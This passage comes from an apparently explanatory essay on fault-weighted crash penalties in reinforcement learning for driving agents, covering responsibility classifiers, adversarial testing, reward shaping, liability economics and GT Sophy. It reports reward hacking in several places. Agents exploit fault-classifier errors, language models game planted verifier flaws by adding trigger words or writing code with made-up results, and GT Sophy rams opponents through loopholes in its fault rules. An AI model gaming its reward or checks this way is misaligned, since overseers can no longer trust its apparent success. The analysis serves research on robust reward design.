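The fall in total crashes is harder to explain. An agent that loses 20 points for every crash has at least as much reason to avoid crashes as one that loses 20 points for only some of them. If drives were scored only by adding 40 points for arriving and subtracting 20 for any crash, the fault-weighted agents would average 23.9 points a drive at intersections and 12.5 at roundabouts, while the agents trained on the uniform penalty would average 19.0 and 5.8. The uniform-penalty agents therefore seem not to have found the best policy for their own reward, and the fault-weighted penalty seems to have made a good policy easier to learn.

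Chen and colleagues would presumably credit the fault labels, which tell the agent which crashes it could have prevented. The smaller penalty could be the cause instead. The fault-weighted formula gives the uniform-penalty agents' crashes an average penalty of about −12 at intersections and −13 at roundabouts, instead of −20. A milder penalty may encourage an agent to explore more early in training. Training a third group of agents that lose 12 or 13 points for every crash would help distinguish between the two explanations.

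A journal version of the study appeared in *IEEE Robotics and Automation Letters* in 2026. According to Shanghai Jiao Tong University, it has the same main results and adds an analysis of the scaling factor λ. The university reports that raising collision penalties did not have the same effect as weighting them by responsibility, and that very severe penalties could make the agent too cautious. This rules out the idea that any change in penalty size would have helped, but the milder uniform penalty remains a possible explanation because the finding concerns larger penalties.

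### Driving straight on

Chen and colleagues also watched their agents in scenes outside the training set. At a crossroads, the agent with the fault-weighted penalty tended to drive straight through instead of hesitating. They attribute this to traffic rules that generally require cars coming from the right to yield, which would put most of the blame for a collision on the other driver. The same agent waited for oncoming traffic before turning left and gave way to cars already on a roundabout.

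The left turns and roundabouts are what a designer would hope for, but driving straight on is harder to judge. Some decisiveness is good, because a driver who has priority but hesitates at every junction is a nuisance and can cause crashes. But a driver with priority must still take reasonable care, and Chen and colleagues explain the agent's behavior by who would be penalized for a crash, not by whether a crash is likely. If the agent brakes when the other car fails to yield, it has learned something close to the law; if it carries on, it has learned only that it won't be penalized for the crash. The published frames show a steady crossing, which doesn't establish which of these it has learned.

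The rule also needs checking, because many countries that drive on the right have the opposite default and require drivers to give way to traffic from the right. If the classifier has the rule backwards, the agent drives assertively in situations where it should yield.

Chen and colleagues do not say who or what assigned responsibility for the crashes in their results, but the obvious tool was the classifier that had set the penalties. If they used it, any classifier error that the agent had learned to exploit would also look like an improvement in the results. For example, a primary crash misclassified as secondary would incur no penalty in training and then count as a success in the evaluation. The total crash rate avoids this problem because the simulator detects contact without judging fault. The fall in crashes is therefore more reliable than the split by responsibility, which should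 be checked independently, ideally by people who do not know which agent they are grading.

### Newer responsibility models

Several models from 2026 judge video instead of a single image, which should help them judge speed and timing. *AITP* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) trains a model to name the responsible party in accident videos. It has the same corresponding author as ROAD, Songan Zhang. TrafficRAG, the model in *Traffic Accident Liability Determination* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026), writes a full liability report with a percentage for each party. *Responsibility Distribution Estimation in Ego-View Accident Videos with Multimodal Large Language Models* (Tamura and Shin, 2026) also estimates percentages, from dashcam footage.

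| Study | Who made the reference answers | Agreement with them |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and Zhang | Three trained annotators per video, with safety specialists helping to resolve disagreements | Correct verdict in 73% of accident videos |
| Li and colleagues | Annotators who corrected machine-written descriptions and completed reference reports | Average error of 5.5 percentage points in each party's share |
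| Tamura and Shin | A language model | Average error of 4.9 points in the share of the car with the camera; correct main party in 96.7% of videos |

Tamura and Shin's study has the best figures in the table but the weakest reference answers. They gave a language model eight frames from each accident and all the accompanying written notes, and asked it to divide the responsibility. They then trained a smaller model on its answers. The 96.7% score measures how well the smaller model imitates the larger one, and Tamura and Shin say explicitly that the labels are not legal ground truth. Their percentages all match whole numbers out of 91, so the test set was probably about that size.

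Their model also used information that a simulator would not provide. In the main test, it received the video frames and written notes, which describe the causes of the accident and how to prevent it. When Tamura and Shin removed the frames, the average error rose from 4.9 to 35.1 points. They conclude that the video contains information about responsibility that the text lacks. However, this test kept only the description of the scene, so it seems to have dropped the notes on causes too, which may explain some of the increase.

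Zhou and Zhang have better labels but report a lower score. Their model decides whether one party has the main responsibility, two parties share it equally, or no accident took place. The base model was right about only 19% of accidents, largely because it tended to answer that no accident had taken place. Training it in stages, first on ordinary driving, then on detecting accidents and then on explaining them, raised this to 72%. Looking up the relevant traffic laws added only half a percentage point, whereas the knowledge graph in ROAD added 16 points at intersections and 9 at roundabouts, possibly because the ROAD labelling model had no special training on accidents and so had more to gain from the rules.

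The three answers would map easily onto ROAD's ratios of 1, 0.5 and 0, but they are coarse. Main responsibility means more than 70% of the fault, and equal responsibility means roughly 50–60%. A 65–35 split doesn't clearly fit either category, and the definitions give no percentage for the driver with the smaller share.

TrafficRAG does give percentages, and Li and colleagues tested where its accuracy comes from by removing its two reference collections, one of 265 legal provisions and the other of 671 past cases:

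| What the model could consult | Average error in each party's share |
|---|---|
| Neither collection | 31.8 points |
| Legal provisions only | 23.6 points |
| Past cases only | 15.7 points |
| Both | 10.4 points |
| Both, keeping only provisions and cases that fit each other | 5.5 points |

Past cases helped more than the law did, which makes sense if traffic rules mostly establish who did wrong and the exact division of responsibility depends on how officials have treated similar crashes. ROAD used only a rulebook, but a reward designer who wants a graded share of responsibility may also need a collection of decided cases.

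TrafficRAG's error of 5.5 points looks small next to its other scores. Only 77.32% of its reports both reached the reference conclusion and cited at least one correct provision. Li and colleagues also revised or dropped cases with unclear facts or weak legal support, the ones people would find hardest. The model covers only Chinese law, and they describe it as an aid whose output needs human review.

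None of these models takes speed or braking data as a direct input. That may be unavoidable with old dashcam footage, but a simulator provides every vehicle's position and speed at every step, and a classifier that reads them directly would avoid many of the errors that come from interpreting images. The three studies also use crashes between road users who weren't trying to influence the model's judgment. A model that is 73% accurate on such crashes may be less accurate on those of an agent that has had millions of steps to find the model's errors.

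### Responsibility learned from human driving

A designer can avoid labels by inferring how drivers share responsibility for avoiding collisions. In *Learning Responsibility Allocations for Safe Human-Robot Interaction with Applications to Autonomous Driving*, Cosner, Chen and colleagues (2023) inferred this division from traffic recordings in Boston's Seaport district.

They begin with a safety margin h for each pair of cars. It is the closest the two would come over the next second if both kept their speed and heading, minus a minimum gap of 0.4 m. The margin may shrink, but only slowly, and more slowly the smaller it gets. Each driver has to do enough to keep it within this limit:

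effect of the driver's own steering and acceleration on h + ½(αh + drift) ≥ γ

The drift is the rate at which the margin would change if neither driver did anything, and α, set to 0.5, determines how fast the margin may shrink. The last term, γ, is the responsibility allocation. A driver is responsible for half the work when γ is zero, more than half when it is positive, and less than half when it is negative. The two drivers' values must add up to at least zero so that all the work is done.

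Suppose one car is catching up with another, and the margin is 2 m and would shrink at 3 m/s if neither driver acted. The limit at that margin is 1 m/s, so the drivers must together reduce the rate by 2 m/s. If γ is 0 for both drivers, each contributes 1 m/s. If γ is 0.5 for the rear driver and −0.5 for the front driver, the rear driver contributes 1.5 m/s by braking and the front driver contributes 0.5 m/s.

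To learn γ, Cosner and colleagues assume that the drivers in the recordings were doing their share. Many values of γ fit this assumption, because a very low γ permits almost any behaviour, so they make γ as high as the recorded driving allows. A neural network estimates γ from an image of the scene and the relative positions and speeds of the two cars. The results mostly agree with common sense. The network gives more responsibility to a car behind than to a car in front, and a car waiting at an intersection is responsible for not interfering with one already crossing.

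Cosner and colleagues used the result to correct a car's actions as it drove, not to set a reward. They took a model that imitates human driving, made it reckless by adding 1 m/s² of acceleration, and let a safety filter change any action that broke the limit. They compared three assumptions about the other driver over 120 ten-second scenes:

| Assumption about the other driver | Safety violations | Distance score | Time off the road |
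|---|---|---|---|
| May do the worst possible thing | 0.833% | 290.21 | 1.48% |
| Does half of the work | 2.50% | 309.21 | 0.59% |
| Does the learned share | 0.833% | 307.84 | 0.54% |

The learned shares were as safe as the worst-case assumption and reduced progress much less. But the violation rates correspond to one of the 120 scenes for each of these methods and three for an equal split, so the learned shares' advantage over an equal split probably comes from two scenes.

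Cosner and colleagues also used the method to examine two crashes. In one, a car turned onto a road in front of another car, which kept accelerating and hit it. The turning car had the greater responsibility at first, but the shares evened out once it was in the lane, and the car behind broke its limit by far more in the last moments. They conclude that the car behind was ultimately culpable, even though the other driver should not have pulled out. They call this analysis subjective and one of many possible readings.

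The larger problem is that the network learns from recordings of what drivers do, which is not always what they should do. If drivers in one city routinely force their way into gaps, the network will learn that the drivers behind are responsible for making room. That may be right for an agent that has to fit in with local traffic, but using it to measure fault would excuse a bad habit because it is common. The training data also left out pedestrians and pairs of cars whose headings differed by more than 100°, so the network has no basis for judging a head-on conflict or a left turn across oncoming traffic.

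### Adversarial cars that look for at-fault crashes

Engineers who test driving software sometimes train the surrounding cars to make it crash. These adversarial cars also need a fault test, because otherwise their easiest way to succeed is to ram the car being tested. An adversarial car earns its reward when the tested car crashes and is to blame, which is the reverse of how ROAD uses fault.

*Multi-Agent Vulnerability Discovery for Autonomous Driving with Hazard Arbitration Reward* gives its adversarial cars +10 when the tested car collides with anyone and −10.5 whenever one of them changes lane or accelerates too sharply, without judging the crash itself. A crash that takes one such move therefore earns a net −0.5, not counting a small extra reward for distance. The adversarial cars learned to trap the tested car by positioning themselves around it. On a highway, one drove in front of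 the tested car and another beside it, and the tested car crashed while trying to overtake through the gap.

Cooperation made the traps much more effective against some driving policies. Against one trained by reinforcement learning, a single adversarial car succeeded in 13.64% of highway runs, and three cars succeeded in 58.24%. Against a second policy, trained with PPO, three cars succeeded in only 3.67%. These rates depend on the assumption that the tested car was at fault whenever the adversarial cars behaved calmly. That is often reasonable, but two cars can box in a third without any sharp movement. The penalty can also be too harsh, because it punishes a careful lane change as much as a reckless one.

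In *AED*, Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2025) had a language model write the reward. In their main example, they wanted crashes in which the tested car was at fault for a bad lane change to the left. The model received a description of such crashes with criteria for responsibility, and wrote six candidate reward programs. The researchers trained adversarial cars on each program, and a person watched videos of the results and picked the best program. The chosen program checked that the tested car had been moving left, limited the adversarial cars' steering and acceleration, and then determined whether the tested car was to blame.

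Even with these checks, only 36.67% of the results were the intended kind of crash. Another 62.33% were what Qiu and colleagues call ineffective, meaning accidents that do not reveal a real fault in the tested car. They attribute these to imperfect rewards, though unfinished learning may explain some of them. This result is some of the more direct evidence that a sensible-looking fault test can fail once an agent trains on it. In the same setting, a reward handwritten by experts produced the intended crash in 58.24% of runs, compared with 32.22% for the language model's program.

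Their remedy was a second reward learned from examples. They took the recorded crashes, marked the intended ones as good and the rest as bad, and trained a model to give the good ones a higher total score. With this model penalising the wrong kinds of crash, the intended kind rose to 88.89%. The important difference from ROAD is that the examples came from cars already trained on the first reward, so they included crashes that reward had failed to prevent. The approach helped much less at roundabouts, where success rates stayed below 25% in every setting.

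In *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026) count a crash as the tested car's fault only if a careful and competent driver would have avoided it in the same situation. They take this standard from a United Nations regulation on automated driving. They trained adversarial cars to produce such crashes, then graded the results with three models of the careful driver: one prescribed by the UN regulation, one from Japan, and one that uses the RSS formulas.

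| Model of the careful driver | Crashes it would have avoided |
|---|---|
| UN regulation | 88.7% |
| Japanese | 79.7% |
| RSS | 97.1% |
| All three | 73.8% |
| None of the three | 2.2% |

Most of the crashes were avoidable under all three models, which is some evidence that the adversarial cars had not just learned the quirks of one. In the remaining 24%, the tested car was at fault under one model but not under another, even though all three are meant to describe a careful driver. Agreement was also lower outside the city streets where the adversarial cars had trained. Under the UN model, the tested car was at fault in 76.4% of crashes on Chinese highways and 57.5% at German roundabouts, where, as Xiao and colleagues point out, a reference driver who can only brake has fewer ways to avoid a crash.

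This definition ignores the other driver's conduct. If an adversarial car cuts in recklessly but leaves just enough room for an alert driver to stop, any crash counts fully against the tested car, although a court would probably assign much of the blame to the car that cut in.

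## How a fault-weighted penalty changes the best policy

Suppose a driving agent approaches a crossroads where it has priority, and another car is coming from the side road. The other driver will probably yield. The agent can go ahead, or it can give up some reward by waiting until the other car has stopped or passed. A fault-weighted penalty changes how much collision risk the agent should accept before it waits.

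### The go-or-wait threshold

Let w be the reward the agent loses by waiting, and assume for simplicity that waiting removes all risk. If the agent goes and the cars collide, it loses the crash penalty C multiplied by its share of responsibility f. If the crash ends the drive, it also loses the reward it would have earned afterwards, L. With a crash probability of p, going loses p(fC + L) on average, so the agent does better by going when

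p < w / (fC + L)

The table gives this limit for a waiting cost of 2 points:

| Agent's share of responsibility | C = 20, drive continues after a crash (L = 0) | C = 20, crash ends the drive (L = 40) | C = 2,000, crash ends the drive (L = 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3.3% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 4% | 0.2% |
| 0 | No limit | 5% | 5% |

If the drive continues after a crash, the best policy for an agent with no responsibility is to go even when a crash is certain. If a crash ends the drive, the agent loses its future reward, which acts as a crash penalty regardless of fault. An agent with no responsibility then accepts only 1.5 times as much risk as a fully responsible one.

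All the limits for C = 20 are far too high for a real road. Increasing the crash penalty, the usual remedy, lowers the limit only when the agent bears some responsibility (last column). For an excused crash, the limit stays at 5% however large C is, though a minimum penalty for every crash would lower it.

L also varies during a drive and during training. With a discount factor of 0.99 and ten decisions a second, an arrival reward of 40 points that is twenty seconds away is worth about 5.4 points now. If the agent has nothing else to lose, it should go at any risk below 37% when f is 0. An untrained agent that reaches its destination in one drive out of ten has an L of about 4 even without discounting, which raises the limit to 50%. The agent therefore loses least from an excused crash when it drives badly, which is when it has most of its crashes.

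In ROAD, when another car was plainly not going to yield and the classifier would label a crash as not the agent's fault, the fault labels gave the agent no reason to brake, but the arrival reward still gave it some.

### When the fault verdict is wrong

Suppose a classifier wrongly excuses a random fraction m of at-fault crashes and wrongly blames the agent for a random fraction q of the others. The average penalty is then C(1 − m) for an at-fault crash and Cq for any other, a difference of C(1 − m − q). With C at 20, L at 40 and both error rates at 20%, the agent's limits are 3.6% when it is at fault and 4.5% when it is not, compared with 3.3% and 5% without errors. Random errors make the agent treat the two kinds of crash more alike, but they do not favour any particular manoeuvre.

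The same factor, one minus both error rates, appears in research on language models trained with a verifier, a program that marks answers right or wrong. Training reinforces the answers marked right. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of verifier errors and concluded that the structure of the errors matters more than their rate. Random errors mostly slow learning, although Gupta and Joshi cite one model whose performance collapsed when 30% of the rewards were randomly flipped. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports that a model's peak score on programming tests fell only from 0.892 to 0.851 when both error rates rose from 5% to 40%. At 50%, where the verdicts contain no information, the model still scored 0.781, so much of its score probably reflects ability it had before training.

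A designer who knows the classifier's error rates can correct for them. In *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, Wang, Liu and Li (2018) replace each observed reward with one that is right on average. In five Atari games with 10% of rewards wrong, this raised the average score of agents trained with PPO by 84.6%. Applied to the crash penalties above, their formula subtracts 26.7 points when the classifier labels the agent at fault and adds 6.7 when it labels the agent not at fault. If the errors are random, the average penalty is 20 points for at-fault crashes and 0 for other crashes. But if the classifier reliably labels the agent not at fault in some kind of crash, the agent earns 6.7 points for every crash of that kind.

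Estimates of a graded share of responsibility can be too high or too low, and if these errors average zero, the average penalty is still correct. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) proves that such noise leaves the average direction of learning unchanged for a basic reinforcement-learning algorithm. A yes-or-no verdict lacks this advantage because its errors about a fully responsible agent cannot average zero, since the only possible mistake is to excuse the agent.

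Systematic errors are more dangerous because the agent can learn to trigger them. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted errors in a perfect verifier and used it to train two language models on arithmetic. In some runs the verifier accepted any answer that contained a chosen word, like a classifier that excuses every crash of one kind. When the word was "Certainly", the models added it to mostly correct working, and their improvement stalled. When the word was "python", they wrote imitation code with made-up results. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy was 0.6% with this flaw, against 85.6% with a correct verifier.

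The verifier's error rate at the start of training did not predict these outcomes. Egashira and colleagues saw complete collapse even when the verifier initially accepted very few wrong answers. The outcomes depended on how often the model produced the trigger by chance and how much higher those answers scored than its others. A driving agent that often scrapes other cars while learning to merge will soon learn whether the classifier counts scrapes as its fault, but it may not find a flaw that requires a rare sequence of movements.

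Wrongful penalties did less harm in these experiments. When the verifier rejected correct answers in one format, the models switched to another and kept improving. A driving agent may not have such an easy alternative. Under a fault rule that penalizes it for every frontal contact, even when another car swerves in front of it, the agent can only leave very large gaps or drive slowly to avoid the penalty.

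A fault classifier's accuracy on crashes from before training can therefore be badly misleading. Suppose its only error is wrongly excusing merging scrapes, which are 2 of the 100 crashes in its test set, so it is 98% accurate. If training cuts the other crashes to 5 and raises the scrapes to 20, the classifier judges only 5 of the 25 new crashes correctly, an accuracy of 20%. Gupta and Joshi describe a language-model verifier that correctly rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one. Nobody has yet directly measured how far tests on fixed answers understate errors during training.

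*RIME* (2024) proves that if the reward is wrong by at most δ on average, the estimated value of a policy is wrong by at most δ/(1 − γ). With γ at 0.99, an average error of 0.01 points a step can add up to an error of one point in the estimated value. The average must be taken over the situations this policy encounters, not those an earlier policy encountered. In a traffic example from *Correlated Proxies* (2024), average speed is a good guide to commute times in ordinary human driving, but a policy trained to maximise average speed did worse on the true objective than typical human drivers.

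### Which reward changes are harmless

Even a perfect fault verdict changes what the agent is trying to achieve. A designer might regard the fault weight as a training aid that helps the agent learn the same driving faster. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which additions to a reward are guaranteed to be only that. At each step, the designer may add

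F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s is the state before the step and s′ the state after it. The potential Φ can be any function that gives a number to each state. For instance, it might be 10 when the agent has a safe gap to the car ahead and 0 when it does not. With γ at 0.99, the agent gains 9.9 points when it opens a safe gap and loses 10 when it closes the gap again.

Over a whole drive of T steps, the discounted additions nearly all cancel:

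F₀ + γF₁ + γ²F₂ + … = γᵀΦ(final state) − Φ(first state)

If the potential is zero wherever a drive can end, the sum is −Φ(first state), which the agent cannot affect. The sum is therefore the same for every policy, so the best policy does not change. An agent can still receive a positive amount at particular steps, but it cannot raise its overall return by going round in circles, as *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains.

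*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also requires the condition about endings, which matters for driving because a crash often ends the drive. If a designer gives crashed states a potential of −20, the total shaping reward depends on whether the agent crashed, so the shaping term acts as an ordinary crash penalty instead of only aiding training.

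A fault weight generally falls outside the guarantee for the same reason. Replacing a uniform penalty with a fault-weighted one adds (1 − f)C only at the moment of a crash. The change therefore adds more to a drive that ends in an excused crash than to one that begins identically and reaches its destination. In the go-or-wait example, suppose C is 20, the penalty for waiting is 2, the crash risk is 15% and no future reward is at stake. Going loses an average of 3 points under the uniform penalty, so the agent should wait. If the agent's share of responsibility is 0.5, going loses an average of only 1.5 points under the fault-weighted penalty, so it should go.

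A fault weight does not always change the best policy. According to the formal statement quoted in *Robusta* (2021), an addition to the reward that lacks the potential-based form is certain to change the best policy only in some possible environments. If excused crashes were equally likely however the agent drove, waiving the penalty would raise every policy's expected return by the same amount, and the best policy would stay the same. Few crashes are like this, because the agent could usually have reduced the risk by waiting. Converting the reward into a potential-based one does not reliably avoid the problem. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes a method for converting any reward this way, but also later work showing that the conversion can still change the best policy.

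A designer may want to change the best policy if a uniform penalty was the wrong objective. They then have to justify the fault weight as a description of how the car should drive, and faster learning doesn't justify it. A designer who wants only faster learning can put responsibility into the potential, for example by lowering the potential whenever the agent breaks the RSS safe distance. The agent then loses points as soon as it creates the danger and regains them when the danger ends, even if it ends in a crash, so an agent that crashes still receives the full penalty overall. *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning* (2019) identifies better credit assignment as the main benefit of potentials, meaning that the agent can more easily tell which actions led to a good or bad result.

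### Liability rules and the care they produce

Economists have studied the effect of fault on drivers' incentives since the 1960s. In their standard model, people choose the level of care that minimises their own costs, much as an agent maximises its reward. Shavell (2002), in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, gives an example in which an accident does harm of 100 and only the driver can prevent it:

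| Driver's care | Cost of care | Accident probability | Driver's average total cost under strict liability | Driver's average total cost under negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 15% | 15 | 15 |
| Moderate | 3 | 10% | 13 | 3 |
| High | 6 | 8% | 14 | 6 |

Under strict liability, the driver pays for every accident, which resembles a uniform crash penalty. Under negligence, the driver pays only if they take less than the required care, here moderate care, much like a fault weight that is always 0 or 1. Moderate care costs the driver least under both rules, and it also gives the lowest combined cost of care and harm.

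Under a negligence rule, the driver's costs drop sharply at the standard of care. Going from no care to moderate care reduces the average harm by only 5, but it reduces the driver's own costs by 12 because it removes all liability. The rule can therefore still lead the driver to take moderate care when the penalty is too small. If damages were only 50, a strictly liable driver would do best by taking no care, at a cost of 7.5 against 8 for moderate care. A driver under the negligence rule would still choose moderate care, at a cost of 3. This is an advantage of a well-designed fault rule, because reward designers often have to guess how large a crash penalty should be.

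The disadvantage is that the driver has no reason to exceed the standard, or to take care in ways the standard leaves out. Shavell's example is how often a driver checks the mirror, which a court can hardly determine. A simulator records everything, but a fault rule may still leave out much of it. NAVSIM's test, for instance, doesn't include how fast a car approached a junction.

Uncertainty about the verdict can instead make drivers too careful. In another of Shavell's examples, courts misjudge a driver's care by one level about a third of the time and by two levels 5% of the time. High care now costs 5 and leaves a 9% risk of an accident. The driver's average costs are 9.3 with no care, 6.3 with moderate care and 5.45 with high care. High care is the cheapest because it makes a mistaken finding of negligence less likely. A fault classifier that is unreliable on borderline driving could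 make an agent overcautious in the same way.

The rules differ more when both parties can prevent the accident. Suppose care costs a driver 3 and a cyclist 2. The accident probability is 15% if neither takes care, 12% if only the cyclist does, 10% if only the driver does and 6% if both do. Shavell works out what each would choose:

| Rule | Driver | Cyclist | Average cost to both together |
|---|---|---|---|
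| No liability | No care | Care | 14 |
| Strict liability | Care | No care | 13 |
| Negligence | Care | Care | 11 |
| Comparative negligence | Care | Care | 11 |

Strict liability fails here because the driver's payments fully compensate the cyclist, who then has no reason to be careful. Under negligence, a careful driver pays nothing, so the cyclist bears the loss and takes care to avoid it. Comparative negligence divides the loss only when both are careless. A careless party bears the whole loss if the other is careful, so the exact division doesn't affect what either chooses. Shavell credits Brown (1973) with the first formal proof that negligence rules lead both sides to take the right amount of care.

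That proof assumes that both sides respond to the rule, but replayed cars and simulated drivers that follow a fixed formula do not. If the cyclist in the example is always careless, a careless driver pays their share of an average loss of 15, while a careful one spends 3 on care. The driver then takes care only if their share would be above 20%. How a fault classifier divides responsibility therefore matters most when the agent trains among careless drivers.

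Di, Chen and Talley (2019), in *Liability Design for Autonomous Vehicles and Human-Driven Vehicles*, apply comparative negligence to roads that automated cars share with human drivers. Their formula for the automated car's share of a loss is

share = (σ_A / c_A) / (σ_A / c_A + σ_H / c_H)

where c_A and c_H are the care taken by the automated car and the human, and σ_A and σ_H are the standards that the law sets for them. If the standards are equal and the automated car takes twice as much care, it bears a third of the loss. The share never reaches zero, so there is no jump at the standard, and extra care always reduces what a party pays. Used as a fault weight, a formula like this would leave some penalty on every crash.

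### How often to take the risk

Liability also affects how much people drive, which economists call their activity level. In Shavell's example, a risky activity brings a benefit of 40 the first time, 20 the second, 9 the third and 2 the fourth. Each time also requires care costing 3 and causes average accident losses of 10. A strictly liable person stops after two, because a third would bring a benefit of 9 at a cost of 13. Under negligence, a careful person does it a third time, because they aren't liable for the losses and their only cost is the 3 for care.

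For a driving agent, the activity might be overtaking, changing lane or choosing a route with many difficult junctions. A fault rule that is applied to each manoeuvre separately can excuse every resulting crash, even if the agent overtakes far too often. A uniform penalty would make the agent weigh the benefit of each extra overtaking manoeuvre against the added risk.

Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, proved that no liability rule based on care and harm can lead both parties to choose the right activity level. Each would have to bear the whole loss, which is impossible when one party's payment compensates the other. A reward designer can penalize every agent in a collision for the full harm, because no agent receives another's penalty. This is a strong argument for a uniform penalty, at least if the penalty is large enough to represent the harm to everyone.

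Shavell later proposed something similar for real roads. In *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), he argues that driver fault will be largely irrelevant to reducing risk once most travellers are passengers. In his model, ordinary strict liability for manufacturers would tend to leave accident risks unchanged. He prefers strict liability with damages that go to the state instead of the victim.

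### A driver that cannot be hurt

The comparison with accident law fails when the agent is not at fault. A negligence rule gives a cyclist a reason to be careful because an injured cyclist suffers even if nobody is legally to blame. An injury doesn't affect the agent unless the reward includes it. If the designer waives the penalty for these crashes and the drive continues, the agent gains nothing by taking care, like a cyclist who is fully compensated for any injury.

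The reward lost when a drive ends, L, can partly make up for the injury missing from the penalty. In the cyclist example, taking care lowers the agent's reward by 2 and the risk of a collision from 10% to 6%, so it is worthwhile only if L is above 50. But L does not depend on who was hurt, so an agent with no responsibility for a collision loses the same future reward whether it scrapes a van or kills a pedestrian who stepped out against a red light.

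Accident law has a related problem with injurers who cannot pay. Shavell points out that someone with few assets treats any larger loss as equal to those assets, and so takes too little care. An agent whose drive ends at the first contact has a similar limit on what it can lose. Once a crash is certain, it has no reason to brake to soften the impact unless the penalty grows with speed and the fault weight is above zero.

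### The case for fault weighting

Fault weighting can make learning easier by removing some of the noise from the reward. In the earlier example of a junction, one crossing in a hundred ends in an unavoidable crash. With C at 20 and L at 40, the agent loses 60 points in each such crash under a uniform penalty, and 40 if the classifier excuses it. The variance from these crashes falls by 56%, so the agent needs fewer than half as many crossings to average it out. This is a substantial benefit if the classifier is right, but the classifier may excuse a crash that looks unavoidable in its last second and was easy to prevent five seconds earlier.

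Fault weighting also lets a designer make priority affect the agent's choice directly, and not only through its predictions of what others will do. Suppose going ahead would lead to a crash in 4% of crossings. Under a uniform penalty, an agent with an L of 40 should wait whether or not it has priority. A designer could make it go more often by cutting the crash penalty, but it would then also go more often at junctions where it ought to yield. A fault weight changes its behaviour only where it has priority. In practice, the two penalties would often produce more similar behaviour than this example suggests, because most drivers yield to a car with priority and the agent can learn from this that going is safe.

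An agent that always gives way may also encourage others to take advantage of it. Di and colleagues cite a model by Chatterjee and Davis in which human drivers react more slowly and follow more closely as automated cars become more common. They also cite work by Millard-Ball suggesting that pedestrians may cross recklessly in front of automated cars because they expect the cars to stop. In their own simulations, human drivers take less care when they believe the road has become safer. These results come from models, but they are a reason to want a car that does not always yield when it has priority. Training among replayed cars would not show the benefit of such a policy, because recorded drivers cannot learn that an agent always yields.

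## Gran Turismo Sophy: an agent that found loopholes in fault penalties

Engineers at Sony AI, a research lab that Sony set up in 2020, trained Gran Turismo Sophy (GT Sophy) to beat the best human players of Gran Turismo Sport, a realistic PlayStation racing game. Their early agents lost points for every collision and drove too timidly to win. The engineers then tried to penalise only the collisions that the agent caused, but it learned to hit other cars in ways that their rules didn't penalise. Sony AI's *Don’t Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022) gives the fullest account. The formulas come from the project's paper in *Nature*, *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022).

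### The racing reward and the stewards

GT Sophy set its steering and throttle or brake ten times a second. Its main reward was the distance covered along the track since the last decision. With this reward alone, an agent behind a fast opponent learned to follow it and collect points without risking a crash. Wurman and colleagues therefore added a passing bonus, which grew with every metre the agent gained on a nearby car and turned negative when that car gained on the agent. The bonus depended only on the gap between the two cars, so the agent earned as much by slowing the other car as by speeding up, and shoving an opponent wide could earn as much as passing it cleanly.

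In the published training code, each run continues until its limit, no matter what the cars hit. This is the case in the go-or-wait example where L is zero. If no penalty applies, an agent that crashes loses only speed and position from the contact itself.

In competitive Gran Turismo, human referees called stewards decide who deserves a penalty. Penalised drivers must slow to 100 km/h in certain parts of the track. Stewards generally accept a little accidental contact and consider its context, including what happened to the cars immediately afterwards. The agent received a signal from the game when it touched another car, but the signal didn't show whether a steward would object.

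### From timid to aggressive

In the first tests against expert players, at the game's developer, Polyphony Digital, the agent sometimes braked because another car was near or gave way as one approached. Opponents could have learned to exploit this. To show the effect more clearly, the engineers trained an agent with very large collision penalties. It pulled over, waited for the other cars to pass and then drove alone. This policy is reasonable with penalties that large, because the agent loses its places once and can then collect progress points on an empty track.

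Sony AI lists the penalties for collisions that opponents caused as one of several reasons for the timidity. GT Sophy's early agents were also less skilled at driving close to other cars, so they had good reason to keep away. Fixed penalties can also make an agent timid even when no other driver could be at fault. *Super-Human Performance in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes an earlier agent that raced against the clock and lost a fixed amount of reward for touching a wall. Depending on the size of the penalty, it either ignored the walls or braked to a standstill.

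Sophy's engineers decided to penalise only the collisions that the agent caused. They considered a fault classifier, like the one Chen and colleagues later used in ROAD, but didn't have enough labelled collisions to train one, so they wrote rules by hand, based on their limited data and conversations with stewards. They tried several versions, and the agent found ways to hit opponents without a penalty under every one. Wurman and colleagues report that as the engineers tried to model blame more accurately, stewards and test drivers judged the resulting agents much too aggressive.

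In an internal test just over a week before GT Sophy's first event against top players, in July 2021, the agents pushed opponents out of the way and blocked cars that tried to pass. Polyphony Digital's drivers warned that officials would throw such agents out of the event. Sony AI's *Gran Turismo Sophy™, Five Years On* (2026) describes the crashes as "on purpose", but the reward is enough to explain them, because a collision that gains a place and carries no penalty scores better than staying behind.

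Sony AI's accounts describe the loopholes only in general terms. They don't include the discarded rules or a count of the collisions those rules left unpenalised, so there are two possible explanations for the aggression. The agent may have learned to cause particular kinds of contact that a rule missed. For instance, if a rule penalised only the car behind, an agent half a length ahead could turn into its rival without penalty. A selective rule also penalises fewer collisions overall, which would make an agent take more risks even if the rule had no gaps. Sony AI clearly believes the first explanation, and its engineers watched the agents drive, but the published evidence doesn't show how much the second contributed.

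The blocking is harder to attribute to a fault rule. A car can move across the track to stop a pass without touching its opponent, and no collision penalty applies without a collision, however accurate the fault rule is. The passing bonus also gives the agent a reason to block, since the agent loses points whenever the car behind gains ground.

### Three penalties in place of one verdict

With a week left, the engineers stopped trying to excuse the agent altogether. They gave it a small penalty for any contact and larger ones for contact that a steward would probably punish. At each step, the total is

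penalty = c·(any contact) + r·Σ|v − vᵢ|² + u·(unsporting contact)

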